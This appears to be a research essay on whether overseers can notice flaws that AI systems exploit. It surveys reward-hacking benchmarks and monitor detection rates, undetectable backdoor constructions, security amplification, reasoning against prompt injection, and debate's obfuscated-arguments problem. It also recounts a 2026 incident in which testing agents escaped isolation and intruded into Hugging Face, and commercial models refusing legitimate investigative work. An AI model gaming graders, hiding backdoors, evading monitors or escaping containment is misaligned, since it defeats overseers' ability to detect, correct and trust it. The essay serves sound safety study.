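Other benchmarks give similar evidence, but with very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with tools and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models often acknowledged a game's rules before breaking them, and that a model that hacked once almost always hacked again, which is unlikely to be chance.

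These rates depend heavily on how easy the shortcut is to reach, so their average would mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, does not conclude from comparisons between models that larger ones hack more, but it treats one comparison within a model family as suggestive. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of Thaman's tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

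### Whether another model recognises them

Even if an agent knows it is cheating, that is of little use to an overseer who can't tell. The judges that Prasad and colleagues used agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but they were mostly confirming a flaw they had been told about. Their instructions described the shortcut planted in each task, and they could see the scores on the hidden test.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) is a harder test of noticing. It gives agents programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Two monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, then read the transcripts. They caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on one set of tasks, but only 42 to 50% on another set with larger programs spread over many files. Some of the cheating they missed was quite sophisticated. The monitors also had a narrower task than a real overseer would, since they were looking specifically for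 cheating.

An overseer also has to tell an exploit from an honest mistake, or it will raise too many false alarms. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) collected 60 runs by an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The agent successfully exploited its grader in 12 runs and failed honestly in 35. The paper evaluated monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter monitor reached 0.62 and 0.69, and a more capable Gemini model reached 0.77 or 0.84 depending on the setup. A rule-based detector reached 0.98.

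These figures are rough because there were only 12 exploits. Still, the small monitor was about the same size as the agent and did little better than guessing, so exploiting the grader seems to have been easier than noticing the exploit in this setting. The rule's success suggests that the evidence was visible to anyone who knew what to look for.

### The record that blind search leaves

A search that improves a score usually leaves a record of the score going up. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, hacking became common only after well over a hundred training steps, and the pass rate on the complete tests started to fall around step 100, which would have been visible to anyone monitoring it. In the two regression tasks of Prasad and colleagues, the error on the hidden test exceeded the public error by a median of 1.005 in hacking runs and 0.012 in the others. An overseer who sees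 such a gap has good reason to suspect a flaw, even without knowing what it is, and can stop training while someone investigates.

The rising score by itself is much weaker evidence, because real improvement also raises it. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained improved on both sets of tests for the first hundred steps. The overseer needs a second measurement that training doesn't optimise, but using it repeatedly gradually leaks information about it. A fuller set of tests can serve as that measurement for programming tasks. When only a human can judge the model's advice, the flawed human judgement may be the only measurement available, and the record then shows only that people like the model more and more.

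### Exploiting a difference that nobody can see

The experiments leave open whether a capable system must eventually understand a flaw it exploits. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a case where it doesn't. Suppose an AI system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to footage of happy people. Some of those actions make people happy, and others tamper with the cameras. If nothing inside the predictor distinguishes the two, the planner may choose tampering, and nobody could find this out by asking the predictor, even if it answered honestly.

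The post's analogy is an old test for prime numbers. To check whether n is prime, Fermat's test picks a random number a below n and asks whether

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n),

that is, whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes and almost every other number fails for some a. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Now suppose someone uses the test to search for a prime with some further property, and that the property is rare among primes and common among composites. The search may well return a Carmichael number, having exploited the test's flaw without any step that distinguishes the two kinds of number.

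Mathematicians have efficient tests that distinguish primes from the composite numbers that pass Fermat's test, so noticing is possible here. But they found those tests only in the 1970s, after using Fermat's for a long time, and the post argues that a learning process might likewise find the weaker test and never the stronger one. Its author knew of no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that produce the same result and can't be told apart by any efficient method. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out hidden tampering. He also called the scenario extremely weird, because a system that can't tell people from faked footage would seem to understand people very poorly.

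### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

There are proofs that flaws planted on purpose can be easier to exploit than to notice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have planted a backdoor that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could then sell this service to applicants.

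Their first construction uses digital signatures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. The company takes an ordinary loan model and adds a step that reads the low-order digits of an application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A random application has a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature, so the bank could test the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the original.

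This guarantee covers a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. If the bank could read the program, it would find a signature check, which a loan model has no use for. It would then have noticed the backdoor but still be unable to exploit it, because that requires forging a signature. Noticing the same flaw is therefore either practically impossible or fairly easy, depending on whether the overseer can read the program.

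The second construction can stay hidden even from someone who inspects the model's internals. Some learning methods begin by drawing random numbers that become part of the model. One such method, random Fourier features, computes many randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input and learns how to weight them. A malicious trainer runs the method faithfully on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that makes the backdoor work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a clean model better than by guessing, even with the complete model and training data, provided that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. They prove something similar for simple neural networks with one hidden layer. They leave open whether anyone can do this to other popular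 training methods.

E(v) is tiny for someone with the key, and N(v) is infeasibly large for someone without it. But this compares parties with different information. For the signature backdoor, someone without the key can't exploit the flaw either. Even seeing other people's doctored applications wouldn't help, because each signature is valid for only one application. The proofs therefore don't refute the claim for equally informed parties. They show how large an advantage private information can give, and an AI system may well have information about itself that its overseer lacks.

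An overseer can sometimes deal with a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the training method correctly, with random numbers that it couldn't choose. They also analyse adding random noise to each input, which can break the trigger if the overseer knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. But an attacker that knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. Training the model for a while longer doesn't reliably help, since they show how to build signature backdoors that survive it. They expect cruder attacks to be easier to find. Existing statistical defences suggest that backdoors planted through corrupted training data probably leave detectable traces.

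### A game between attacker and defender

The bank had to find the backdoor without seeing it used. An overseer who watches a model at work has an easier job, because an attack shows her the trigger. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies when seeing the trigger is enough to detect the attack. It models the problem as a game played with functions that output 0 or 1.

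1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an honest function f from some fixed class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, so f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function in full and must accept in the first case and reject in the second.

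The trigger has to be chosen at random, because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would output 1 on a single random input and 0 on the input the defender was given, so the defender could only guess which function it was.

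With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender does well whenever backdoors are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a prediction for the given input from small samples of the function's behaviour elsewhere, and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer. This wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the normal one. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, that is 99.85%. The method works because a function that differs from a normal one on so few inputs has to be rather unusual, and learning from samples tends to remove the unusual behaviour.

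A defender with realistic computing power can lose badly. The result concerns polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can express practically anything a computer can calculate quickly. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and of efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Such an obfuscator scrambles a program while preserving its behaviour, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started from.

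The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key K, and obfuscates it to get f. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right answer for every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key for every other input and has the wrong answer for x* written into it.

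An intermediate program helps explain why the defender is stuck. Like f*, this program uses the punctured key, but it has the right answer for x* written in. It behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscation prevents the defender from telling them apart. It differs from f* only in the written-in answer, and the defender would need the original key to know which answer is right. No efficient method can therefore do noticeably better than a coin toss, even though the defender has both the whole program and the trigger. The difficulty is purely computational. Because f and f* disagree on just one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game.

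Decision trees are at the other extreme. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches to a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both f and f*, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the functions would disagree on all of them, exceeding the limit ε. So at least one of the leaves must be deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a tree with few leaves, so the deep leaf is most likely in f*.

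The defender can therefore check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches and reject the input if the leaf is too deep. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a 1% tolerance for errors, the defender rejects any input whose leaf covers no more than one in 100,000 inputs, which means a depth of 17 or more. Together, all such leaves cover at most 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%, of inputs, so false alarms stay within the tolerance. If ε is below one in ten billion, the defender also catches at least 99% of triggers. The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, far less than learning the function.

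This is a good example of noticing as defined here, because the defender has a stated reason for suspicion and doesn't need to know the right answer. But the method depends on the structure of trees. For formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", an obvious counterpart would be to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. The paper gives a formula with a single trigger in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time, so this check would not detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that rewriting the formula first might expose it.

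### How far the proofs apply to trained models

Both sets of proofs concern flaws that an adversary planted using cryptographic tools. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out what neural networks are doing.

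The analogy is also imperfect because the game limits the attacker to a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a model that turned against its developers would act on whatever cues its training had happened to make significant. This difference weakens the positive results too, since a defence that learns a cleaner copy of the function may not help if a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. Checks on how a model arrives at an answer, like the one for decision trees, may carry over better, but researchers have very few of them.

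Developers have an advantage over the game's defender because they trained the model themselves. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the original key K could easily find the trigger. For a real model, the training data and the record of how the model changed might serve the same purpose as K. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the defender this kind of information, but nobody has yet shown that having it makes an efficient defence possible.

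## Thinking time

An overseer who can't rule out hidden flaws may still catch an attack if she has enough time. "Time" can mean how long she thinks about one decision, how long she has before the harm occurs, or how many training steps pass before an exploit is fully developed. She can have enough time in one of these senses but not in another.

For deliberation on a single decision, the overseer wins under the same condition as before, N(v) ≤ O for every flaw v with E(v) ≤ A, with both budgets counted in hours. A has to include the training that taught the model to give its answer, which may amount to weeks of search on thousands of processors. An overseer who spends a day on an answer that the model produced in a second may therefore have less of an advantage than those two times suggest.

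Elapsed time depends on the calendar. Let t<sub>n</sub> be the time from the start of an attack until the overseer notices it, t<sub>s</sub> the time she then needs to stop it, and t<sub>h</sub> the time from the start until serious harm. She wins if

t<sub>n</sub> + t<sub>s</sub> < t<sub>h</sub>.

Thinking quickly doesn't help much if nobody is looking. An analyst who could recognise an intrusion in ten minutes is still too late if the damage is done over the weekend and she first opens the log on Monday.

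During training, an overseer has r steps to notice an exploit, where r is the number of steps the exploit takes to go from its first appearance to reliable use. If the first visible sign comes after s steps and she inspects the model every m steps, she may not see the sign until step s + m. She notices in time if s + m < r, provided that training pauses while she inspects. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, sustained hacking began about 64 steps after the pass rate on the complete tests started to fall, so an overseer who ran those tests every 20 steps would have had roughly 40 steps of warning.

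### Security amplification

Christiano proposed security amplification in 2016 as a way to turn extra deliberation into safety. He measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly. He finds this more meaningful than measuring how often a random input causes bad behaviour. If finding a bad input is exponentially hard, the agent won't encounter one in practice.

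The problem is then to use an agent A that runs in a second to build a significantly more secure agent, A⁺, that takes a day. A day has room for 86,400 runs of A one after another, and for more if copies run in parallel. Repeating this directly would be impractical, because a second round built from day-long runs would take about 237 years. Developers would instead train a fast agent to behave like A⁺, a step called distillation, and then amplify the fast agent. The aim is for each agent to inherit fewer of the flaws in the human judgement they started from, even if it is no more capable than the last.

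Christiano wants each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack rather than add a constant amount. Suppose attacking the first agent takes one hour and the attacker has 1,000 hours. If each round doubles the time required, ten rounds raise it to 1,024 hours, just out of reach. If each round adds an hour, ten rounds raise it to only 11 hours, and it takes 1,000 rounds to put the attack out of reach. Doubling also makes it much easier to keep up with an attacker who gets stronger, since four more rounds more than offset a tenfold increase in computing power.

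He also requires the method to fix flaws without discovering what they are, because the defender would have to search everywhere, which she can't do, and the attackers may be smarter than she is. Security amplification is therefore quite different from the proposals that rely on noticing. It tries to raise E(v), and N(v) can stay as high as it was because nobody has to notice flaw v.

His main candidate for doing this was meta-execution, in which no copy of the agent ever looks at the whole input. Each copy sees a small piece, or a description of pieces that other copies hold. In one of his examples, the agent fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy might be told only that there is a sentence with a certain list of words, while other copies each hold one word and answer questions about it. The first copy can work out that the sentence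 says someone is not doing something, and then ask what the activity is. The group can therefore understand the sentence without any one copy reading the phrase.

He makes the example harder by supposing that the agent fails even if it only thinks of the phrase. A copy that read the letters one at a time might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest and fail. His answer is that the copies can treat their input with suspicion and vary their own wording at random. The attacker then can't just write the phrase. She has to engineer a situation in which the copies are likely to produce it themselves, which is probably much harder. (If the phrase were as common as "one more", Christiano would give up on the agent as too insecure to start with.)

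Separating words doesn't help with an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because someone eventually has to judge the whole argument. Christiano hopes that copies could judge it abstractly, by asking whether each conclusion follows from its premises and then whether the sequence of steps ought to have convinced them. The danger is that an argument could also pass this second check, a third check of the second, and so on. If finding such an argument takes effort F, adding rounds can't raise the effort needed to attack the agent above F. For example, if that effort starts at one hour and doubles each round, and F is 50 hours, security stops improving after six rounds. Christiano struggled to construct a plausible example of such an argument, and he wasn't sure that one which passed every check should count as flawed.

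He also states some limits of the method. It can't protect an overseer from the agent the overseer is training, because distillation already requires an overseer who can judge whether that agent is doing the right thing. It removes only flaws that came from the human, not those that the learning process introduces. He also expected it to be hard to tell whether meta-execution improves security, even if it works.

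He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution alone clearly can't work. A related post, *Universality and security amplification*, describes the hope that the simplest successful attack becomes more complex with every round. It also acknowledges that some abilities disappear when copies break tasks down. If nobody in a group is allowed to read a whole French sentence, the group will translate badly, and after enough rounds it may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano hoped to achieve the doubling in each round, but he had no measurements showing that any method achieves it.

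### Inspecting successive models

Hubinger's reply to Dai about slow, continuous training included a more specific plan. If the successive models are M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on, and an attack on the overseer needs at least r steps to develop, then at step i + r − 1 developers amplify the older model M<sub>i</sub> and use the amplified model to inspect every model from M<sub>i+1</sub> to M<sub>i+r−1</sub>. If it finds an attack developing, they return to the model from just before the attack began and retrain from there in a way that fixes the problem.

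With i = 1,000 and r = 50, the inspection happens at step 1,049 and covers 49 models. An attack that started to develop after model 1,000 couldn't finish developing before step 1,050. Hubinger thinks the history is necessary anyway, because understanding what a model is doing requires knowing how and why each part of it arose during training.

Dai was puzzled that a larger r, which should make the problem easier, gives the overseer more models to inspect. Hubinger answered that the overseer could use binary search to find the last model for which oversight works. It would inspect a model in the middle, then continue in the earlier or later half depending on the result, so 49 models would need about six inspections. This assumes that all the acceptable models come before the unacceptable ones. If an attack appeared, faded and came back, the search could stop at the wrong model.

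Dai also asked how many times the amplified overseer would call M<sub>i</sub>, and how anyone could be sure the overseer would at least become suspicious of every possible attack without raising so many false alarms that the system couldn't compete. Hubinger had no worked-out method for finding attacks, but he argued that the overseer doesn't always need one. If it is merely uncertain about a model, developers can retrain the model to be more transparent. He added that many natural attacks exploit something the model knows and its overseer doesn't, and that an overseer built from the model should know everything the model knows.

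Dai replied that ruling out one class of attacks doesn't help much, because a strong argument would have to list every class and show how the overseer catches each. Hubinger agreed, and hoped that a better understanding of transparent models would make this possible, since the overseer could then approve only models it had verified to be transparent.

The plan also depends on a good estimate of r, which neither of them says how to get. If developers assume 50 steps but an attack matures in 30, it could be complete 19 steps before the next inspection. The safe choice is to assume a small r and inspect often, but each inspection takes a lot of computation, and Hubinger himself expects oversight to be very expensive.

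### Whether more reasoning makes models harder to attack

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. If deliberation helps an overseer, attacks on such a model should fail more often when it reasons for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini. Each prompt contained a maths problem, a passage written by an attacker, and an instruction to ignore the passage. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one.

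One attack filled the passage with examples that all ended in the attacker's answer. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In another test, the model had to answer a question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions, and the attacker's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The models had no special training against these attacks, and nobody told them what kind of attack to expect.

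Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. Going from the least reasoning to the most therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts attackers needed, which is about what Christiano wanted from one round of security amplification. The estimates are rough because each is based on 20 successful prompts, and the similar results at the three middle levels give little reason to expect another doubling from more reasoning.

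Extra reasoning helped much less when it was unclear what counted as a violation. An AI attacker that could rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Often it removed the obvious bad intent, such as by asking for an educational comparison of privacy tools instead of ways to avoid detection. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the automated grader and the model's own policies. If they are right, many of the attacker's successes didn't happen because the model misjudged a request, and more reasoning couldn't have prevented them.

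An attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it much easier to fool, though o1-preview resisted better. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops, but a confusing attack might cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so this doesn't show that the extra thinking made the attacks succeed.

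Later work found similar benefits in open models, but not against every kind of attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, limited reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the irrelevant instructions hidden in its input at the lower limit and about 75% at the higher one. The prompt had told it to ignore them, and longer reasoning seems to have helped it remember and apply this. For plainly harmful requests, the extra tokens made no clear difference.

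The condition is that attackers can't see or use the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself contained the material the attacker wanted, longer reasoning did worse. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases without such material fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something harmful, then the probability that L tokens contain at least one such item is at least

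1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much it matters depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked password does harm wherever it appears, but an injected instruction that the model repeats in its reasoning and then rejects may be harmless. A model that uses tools while it reasons is more exposed, since it may act on the instruction before rejecting it.

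Thinking time has a different limit with images. When OpenAI's researchers tested a version of o1 on images altered to fool another company's model, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time when the model reasoned the most. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) discusses these figures and proposes that reasoning helps only if the model can already make reasonable sense of the altered image. In one example, the picture shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. A model trained on altered images mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The ordinary version mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

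McDonald and colleagues tested their explanation on three related models with low, medium and high resistance to altered images. The attacker planted text in an image and then adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat it. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the researchers measured how unlikely the model still was to produce the attacker's text. Adding an instruction to disregard text in the image raised this measure from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most resistant model but made almost no difference for the middle one. The least resistant model did worse with the instruction than without it, and the attack succeeded. More thinking time might not help an overseer with the same kind of flaw, because it would be reasoning from a mistaken reading of the image.

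These experiments support a fairly narrow version of the claim, which is that more deliberation helps when the rule is clear, the overseer can perceive what is wrong, and the attacker can't benefit from the deliberation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The experiments also measure the attacker's effort in examples, attempts or adjustments and the defender's in reasoning, so they can't show who would win if both sides had the same time. And a model that resists an attack hasn't necessarily noticed it, though in some of the reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues print, the model does identify the suspicious passage and explain why it should ignore it.

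### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In a real attack, elapsed time can matter more than deliberation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The times of day come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

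| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team observes agents with internet access that they shouldn't have |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI's responders trace the activity to a security evaluation but advise that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
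| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the security evaluations |
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | The agents take their first action in the intrusion |
| July 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13, 14:14 UTC | The agents take their last action, after Hugging Face's security team has cut network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
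| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in the week of Monday, July 13, after the agents had spent the weekend moving through its systems. By then the agents had obtained credentials and internal data, so noticing came after exploitation. Discovering the intrusion still let the company shut them out before they could do more. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which shortens t<sub>n</sub> without making anyone better at recognising attacks.

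Attributing the intrusion to OpenAI's agents took about another week. Hugging Face could defend its own systems without knowing who was attacking, but only OpenAI could contain the agents at their source, and it didn't start until July 20. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 16 and, four days later, asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and then realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

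OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving at least three times before July 9, but they hadn't recognised how serious it was. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another after the July 5 alert. This is stronger evidence against the assumption that an overseer who notices something will act on it in time than against the idea that noticing is easy.

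The two sides also had different tools. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an open model on its own machines. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the agents because the evaluation was meant to measure their full ability. The dates therefore establish the order of events, but not how much effort noticing would have taken if both sides had had the same budget.

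## Knowledge and reasoning ability

An overseer with plenty of time can still miss an attack because she lacks some fact or can't follow the reasoning. If noticing is easier in this sense, she can notice a flaw with less knowledge or reasoning ability than the attacker needs to exploit it.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

A judge who lacks a fact needs someone to supply it and a way to check it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One debater writes a large change to a program, and a second debater claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The first debater traces through the function and cites a library's documentation for one step. The second answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding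 the rest of the program.

A judge who reasons less well than the debaters is harder to help than one who only knows less, because the correct objection may also take reasoning that she can't follow. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters and judges that largely separated lack of knowledge from weak reasoning. The judges had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument about the harder physics problems being debated without knowing the subject.

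Some knowledge is also hard to pass on to a judge. An experienced physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. A dishonest system could exploit the judge's ignorance of something its opponent knows but can't demonstrate.

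Debate relies on the opponent to supply whatever the judge lacks, so the two debaters need to be equally strong. If both run on the same weights, Bob has the knowledge that Alice would use to deceive the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that models must also get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. Equal weights don't guarantee this, because Alice may have an easier job than Bob.

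### Obfuscated arguments

In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes.

1. Alice claims that the number has no factors apart from 1 and itself. Bob knows this is false, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors.
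2. Alice splits her claim in two. There is no factor below some number X, she says, and none between X and the square root. At least one of these statements is false, but neither debater knows which.
3. Bob chooses one statement to dispute, and Alice splits that one in the same way.
4. After about 1,024 splits, a single candidate is left. The judge divides by it and almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

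The judge can check any single step without error, using one division. But there are about 10<sup>308</sup> candidates, and Bob would have to factor the number to know which one to show her. The prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues analyse has the same structure, but their proof assumes Bob has unlimited computing power to find the false half.

Bob has noticed a flaw, since he can truthfully say that Alice's argument contains an error. But Alice can make the same claim about an honest argument of Bob's, so the judge sees two long arguments, each accused of containing an error somewhere. Suppose each has 10,000 steps and the dishonest one has a single false step. If the judge checks 100 random steps in each, she has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, every step she checks is correct, and she has no reason to prefer either argument.

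Alice can do this with almost any false claim. In an example from formal logic, she defends a false statement F by picking an unrelated statement X that is about 50% likely to be true, then claiming both "X" and "if X, then F". If X is true, the second claim is false; otherwise the first is. She can defend each of these claims in the same way, using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and Bob can only guess at random which one it is.

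Unlike the builder of a cryptographic backdoor, who holds a secret, Alice knows as little as Bob about where the error is. Obfuscated arguments challenge the claim more directly than backdoors do, because exploiting the judge is easier than showing her the flaw even when both debaters have the same knowledge and ability.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate, because Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. They worry more about the physics problems, where honest arguments also depended on many steps. They wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An argument that needs 100 steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, has only a 37%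 chance of being right.

The evidence from these experiments is mostly worked examples. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often such arguments succeeded, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Still, people built these arguments by hand for every physics question they studied, and training a system to win would strongly reward learning to do the same.

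### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in advance. Bob reads the whole argument step by step, so he doesn't have to guess which branch contains the error. He names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the RSA example, Alice would have to write out some 10<sup>308</sup> steps, so she couldn't submit her argument.

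The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

The method also covers steps on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one for a clear methodological flaw. She must estimate the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob challenges her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to it. Small errors could add up over many steps, so the proof requires that the conclusion doesn't change much when all the probabilities shift slightly. If the conclusion can shift by at most K times as much as the probabilities, the number of judgements needed grows as K².

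The protocol assumes that there is a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this assumption may fail. A chain of reasoning that is short for an AI system may become too long to write down when expanded into steps a person can judge. In the earlier code change example, Alice would need documentation that answers every plausible objection before Bob raises it.

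The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and it leaves open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some kinds of step. An attacker would aim for those steps, and Bob couldn't win by pointing them out, since the raters would agree with Alice.

### Estimating instead of locating

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover–estimator debate, which keeps the short, branching format but changes who has to find an error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

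1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob assigns a probability to each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round.
4. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.

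In the earlier rounds, Alice earns smaller rewards for pointing out that Bob's estimate for a claim conflicts with his estimates for its parts.

A debater can't gain much from an error in her own argument that she can't locate. Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. He is certain that her argument fails, though he thinks each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by only about one point.

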